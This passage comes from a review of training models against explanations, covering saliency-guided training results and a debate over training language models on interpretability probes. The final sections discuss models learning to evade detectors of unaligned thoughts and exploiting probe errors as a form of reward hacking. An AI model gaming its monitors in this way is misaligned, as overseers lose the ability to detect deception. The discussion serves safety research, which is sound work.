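| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20, far below chance, to 0.68, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the boxes. GradMask had the best maps but performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.49. This may still be an improvement, because the ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means that it was mostly following the direction of the X-ray. GradMask's result suggests that it suppressed this cue without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

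GradMask did better than the right-for-the-right-reasons loss on both tasks. That fits the earlier two-feature example, which favoured penalising the difference between logits, but the two losses also differ in other ways, so the choice of output may not explain the result.

Viviano and colleagues suggest why the maps failed to follow the predictions. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a filter learned from the lungs can also respond to similar textures in the shoulder. The network may produce attribution outside the mask even though training kept it from learning anything there. The shortcut may also have no particular location. The direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the part inside the boxes, much as the tint colours the clothing.

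These methods can make a model's predictions worse. When the view no longer predicted pneumonia in the training data, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76 and ActDiff only 0.60. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and very large shifts between training and test data. They still came to doubt that developers can use a saliency map to tell whether a network has overfitted.

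### Plausible explanations that are also faithful

Ying and colleagues give a more favourable but qualified account of training with human annotations. They worked on visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture, such as what colour an object is. Earlier research had found that performance improved even when random regions replaced the human annotations, which raised doubts about whether the networks had learned anything from people. Ying and colleagues therefore included random annotations as a control.

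The shifted test set changes how often each type of question occurs, so patterns the model learned from question wording become less useful. The results below are for CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's scores and the annotation, times 100.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions (%) | Accuracy, shifted questions (%) | Plausibility |
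|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.37 | 36.80 | 28.82 |
| Sufficiency | 71.87 | 40.91 | 16.27 |
| Uncertainty | 71.30 | 38.34 | 8.56 |
| Invariance | 71.41 | 38.88 | 28.60 |
| Alignment | 72.04 | 41.61 | 37.20 |
| All four | 72.82 | 43.78 | 22.67 |
| All four, random annotations | 69.70 | 33.28 | not given |

Training with random annotations gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, so the improvement depends on where people marked the image. The combined method also improved accuracy on two datasets of natural photographs. But the most accurate network had less plausible explanations than the ordinarily trained one, and the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy across all the models was only 0.14.

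To explain this, Ying and colleagues grouped four million predictions by how faithful their explanations were. When explanations were most faithful, predictions were right about 90 per cent of the time if the explanation was also maximally plausible, and about 12.5 per cent of the time if it was minimally plausible. When explanations were least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy. They conclude that resemblance to a human explanation is evidence of good reasoning only if the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They acknowledge that the trend isn't necessarily causal. Easy questions could produce correct answers, plausible maps and high faithfulness scores together.

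Alignment alone gained 4.8 points here, far more than in the clothing benchmark. Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. The inputs here were detected objects, each with its own feature vector, so the relevant inputs were a few objects instead of thousands of pixels. The shift was also in the questions, and a network that relies more on the right object may depend less on their wording. In the clothing images, the square competes directly with the object as visual evidence.

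Ying and colleagues also tested, across about 100 models, whether measurements on familiar data can predict accuracy on shifted data. The correlation with shifted accuracy was 0.863 for ordinary accuracy and 0.333 for accuracy on only the annotated regions. Adding this and two similar measurements to ordinary accuracy didn't improve the correlation, which was 0.852. Testing a network on partial images can help explain why its accuracy changed, but it doesn't replace a test set in which the shortcut fails.

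### Targets from known physical causes

An outline of a coat shows where the coat is, but not which features identify it as a coat. In some scientific problems, theory supplies a better target. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a fatigue crack from measurements of how a metal sheet deforms. An ordinary network tends to focus on the crack path, where the measurements contain artefacts. Fracture mechanics has a formula for the stress around the tip, so the researchers could calculate which regions carry information about the tip's position.

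They trained ten networks to match each of two versions of this stress field, one with only the values 0 and 1 and one that fades gradually. As controls, they trained others to highlight irrelevant corners of the image. The saliency maps came from Grad-CAM++, a variant of GradCAM. A prediction on the distant dataset counts as valid if it marks exactly one connected region. A lower deletion score indicates greater faithfulness.

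| Target map | Validation loss | Valid predictions on distant data | Deletion score before guidance | Deletion score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, two values | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Two fading corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both physical targets lowered the prediction loss and made the explanations more faithful, while the misleading targets made the explanations less faithful. Because the controls received the same kind of training but with misleading targets, this is the best evidence among these studies that guidance can improve the map and the model together. It also fits Dembinsky and colleagues' view that even objectives that act on the explanation can help when the annotation reflects a real cause.

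A sound physical basis wasn't enough by itself. On the distant dataset, the graded target did worse than no guidance, and results varied widely between training runs. That dataset has 102 samples and no labels, so a single region in entirely the wrong place would count as valid. Talies and colleagues also chose each network at its lowest validation loss, so the results are the best each method achieved, not what a user should expect. They add that suitable problems are hard to find because few fields have theory that translates into a target map.

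### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Training against a saliency map is one way of using a measurement of a model's internals to train it. Critics fear that this makes the measurement useless. Steven Byrnes's February 2026 blog post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two of these critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability methods "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those methods to tell when a model is misbehaving.

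Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the best-known advocate of the practice. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, accepts that naive versions fail. If the training data teach a model a concept, removing one internal direction for that concept from the gradient eventually stops working, because the model learns to represent the concept another way. McGrath's principle is "not fighting backprop", meaning that a method should influence what a model learns without blocking something that the rest of the loss strongly rewards.

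In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this on false factual claims by the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Using labels from a stronger model with web search, they trained probes to estimate from Gemma's activations whether a claim is false and whether a retraction or correction deals with it properly. Reinforcement learning rewarded the corrections and retractions that the probes scored highly. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so no gradient passes through them and the model can't raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations.

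False claims fell by 58 per cent when the trained model ran with the probes. Grading each correction with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the stronger model as a judge. Goodfire's company post about the same research, *Features as Rewards*, breaks down the reduction. About 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from putting corrections into the text, which kept later sentences from building on earlier errors, and 12.5 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the reduction therefore came from the system as a whole, and much less from a change in the model's own habits. The probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, which is direct evidence against the prediction that they would stop working.

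A frozen copy closes off one way of evading a probe, but the model still gets a higher reward for any text that the probe wrongly approves. The two reward probes had an AUC of 0.88, so they would rank a bad correction above a good one about 12 per cent of the time, and with longer training the model could learn to exploit such errors. Byrnes agrees with the critics about straightforward training of language models, but defends research on designs in which the reward depends on a reading of the system's beliefs and doesn't directly change them. He admits that even in those designs, a deceptive plan that escapes the detector by chance would earn a reward and become more common.

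Results with a smaller model also suggest that the damage isn't inevitable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer less toxic text. Probes remained more accurate when probes supplied the preferences than when a separate classifier did, and training new probes afterwards often restored most of the detection accuracy. But toxicity is visible in the text itself, and the critics worry most about deception, where the output looks fine and the developer can rely only on the internal signal.

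McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and keeping another for testing, though he calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. A held-out tool is useful only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the tool used in training. In the clothing benchmark, for example, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients mostly indicated that the maps had improved after training on the plain gradient, and only the methods that altered the image gave reason to doubt it. McGrath also notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts.

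In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private test of its training platform, Silico, with a reproduction of the probe-reward method. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* rejects blanket objections to such training but warns developers to keep some reliable monitoring methods out of it. Likewise, a developer who trains on gradient saliency maps can still use patching or occlusion as a check, as long as neither is part of the loss.

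### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a method for training gradients or explanations could let readers judge it by reporting the following.

1. The claim, in terms of behaviour, plausibility or faithfulness, and the output number whose gradient the training used.
2. Accuracy on ordinary test data and on data where the shortcut is random or reversed, with the spread over several training runs.
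3. Accuracy on the relevant part of the input alone and on the shortcut alone, as two separate numbers. A difference can grow simply because both fell by unequal amounts.
4. Results for two cheap controls: the same training with random or misleading annotations, and ordinary training on inputs with the irrelevant parts hidden.
5. Plausibility under at least one explanation method that works differently from the one in the loss, such as occlusion for a method that trains gradients.
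6. Faithfulness before and after training, with at least two ways of removing inputs, and a note if the training itself used one of them.
7. Results for every penalty strength, and the data used to choose among them, which should be separate from the final test set.
8. The monitoring methods that stayed out of training, and whether they still work on the trained model.
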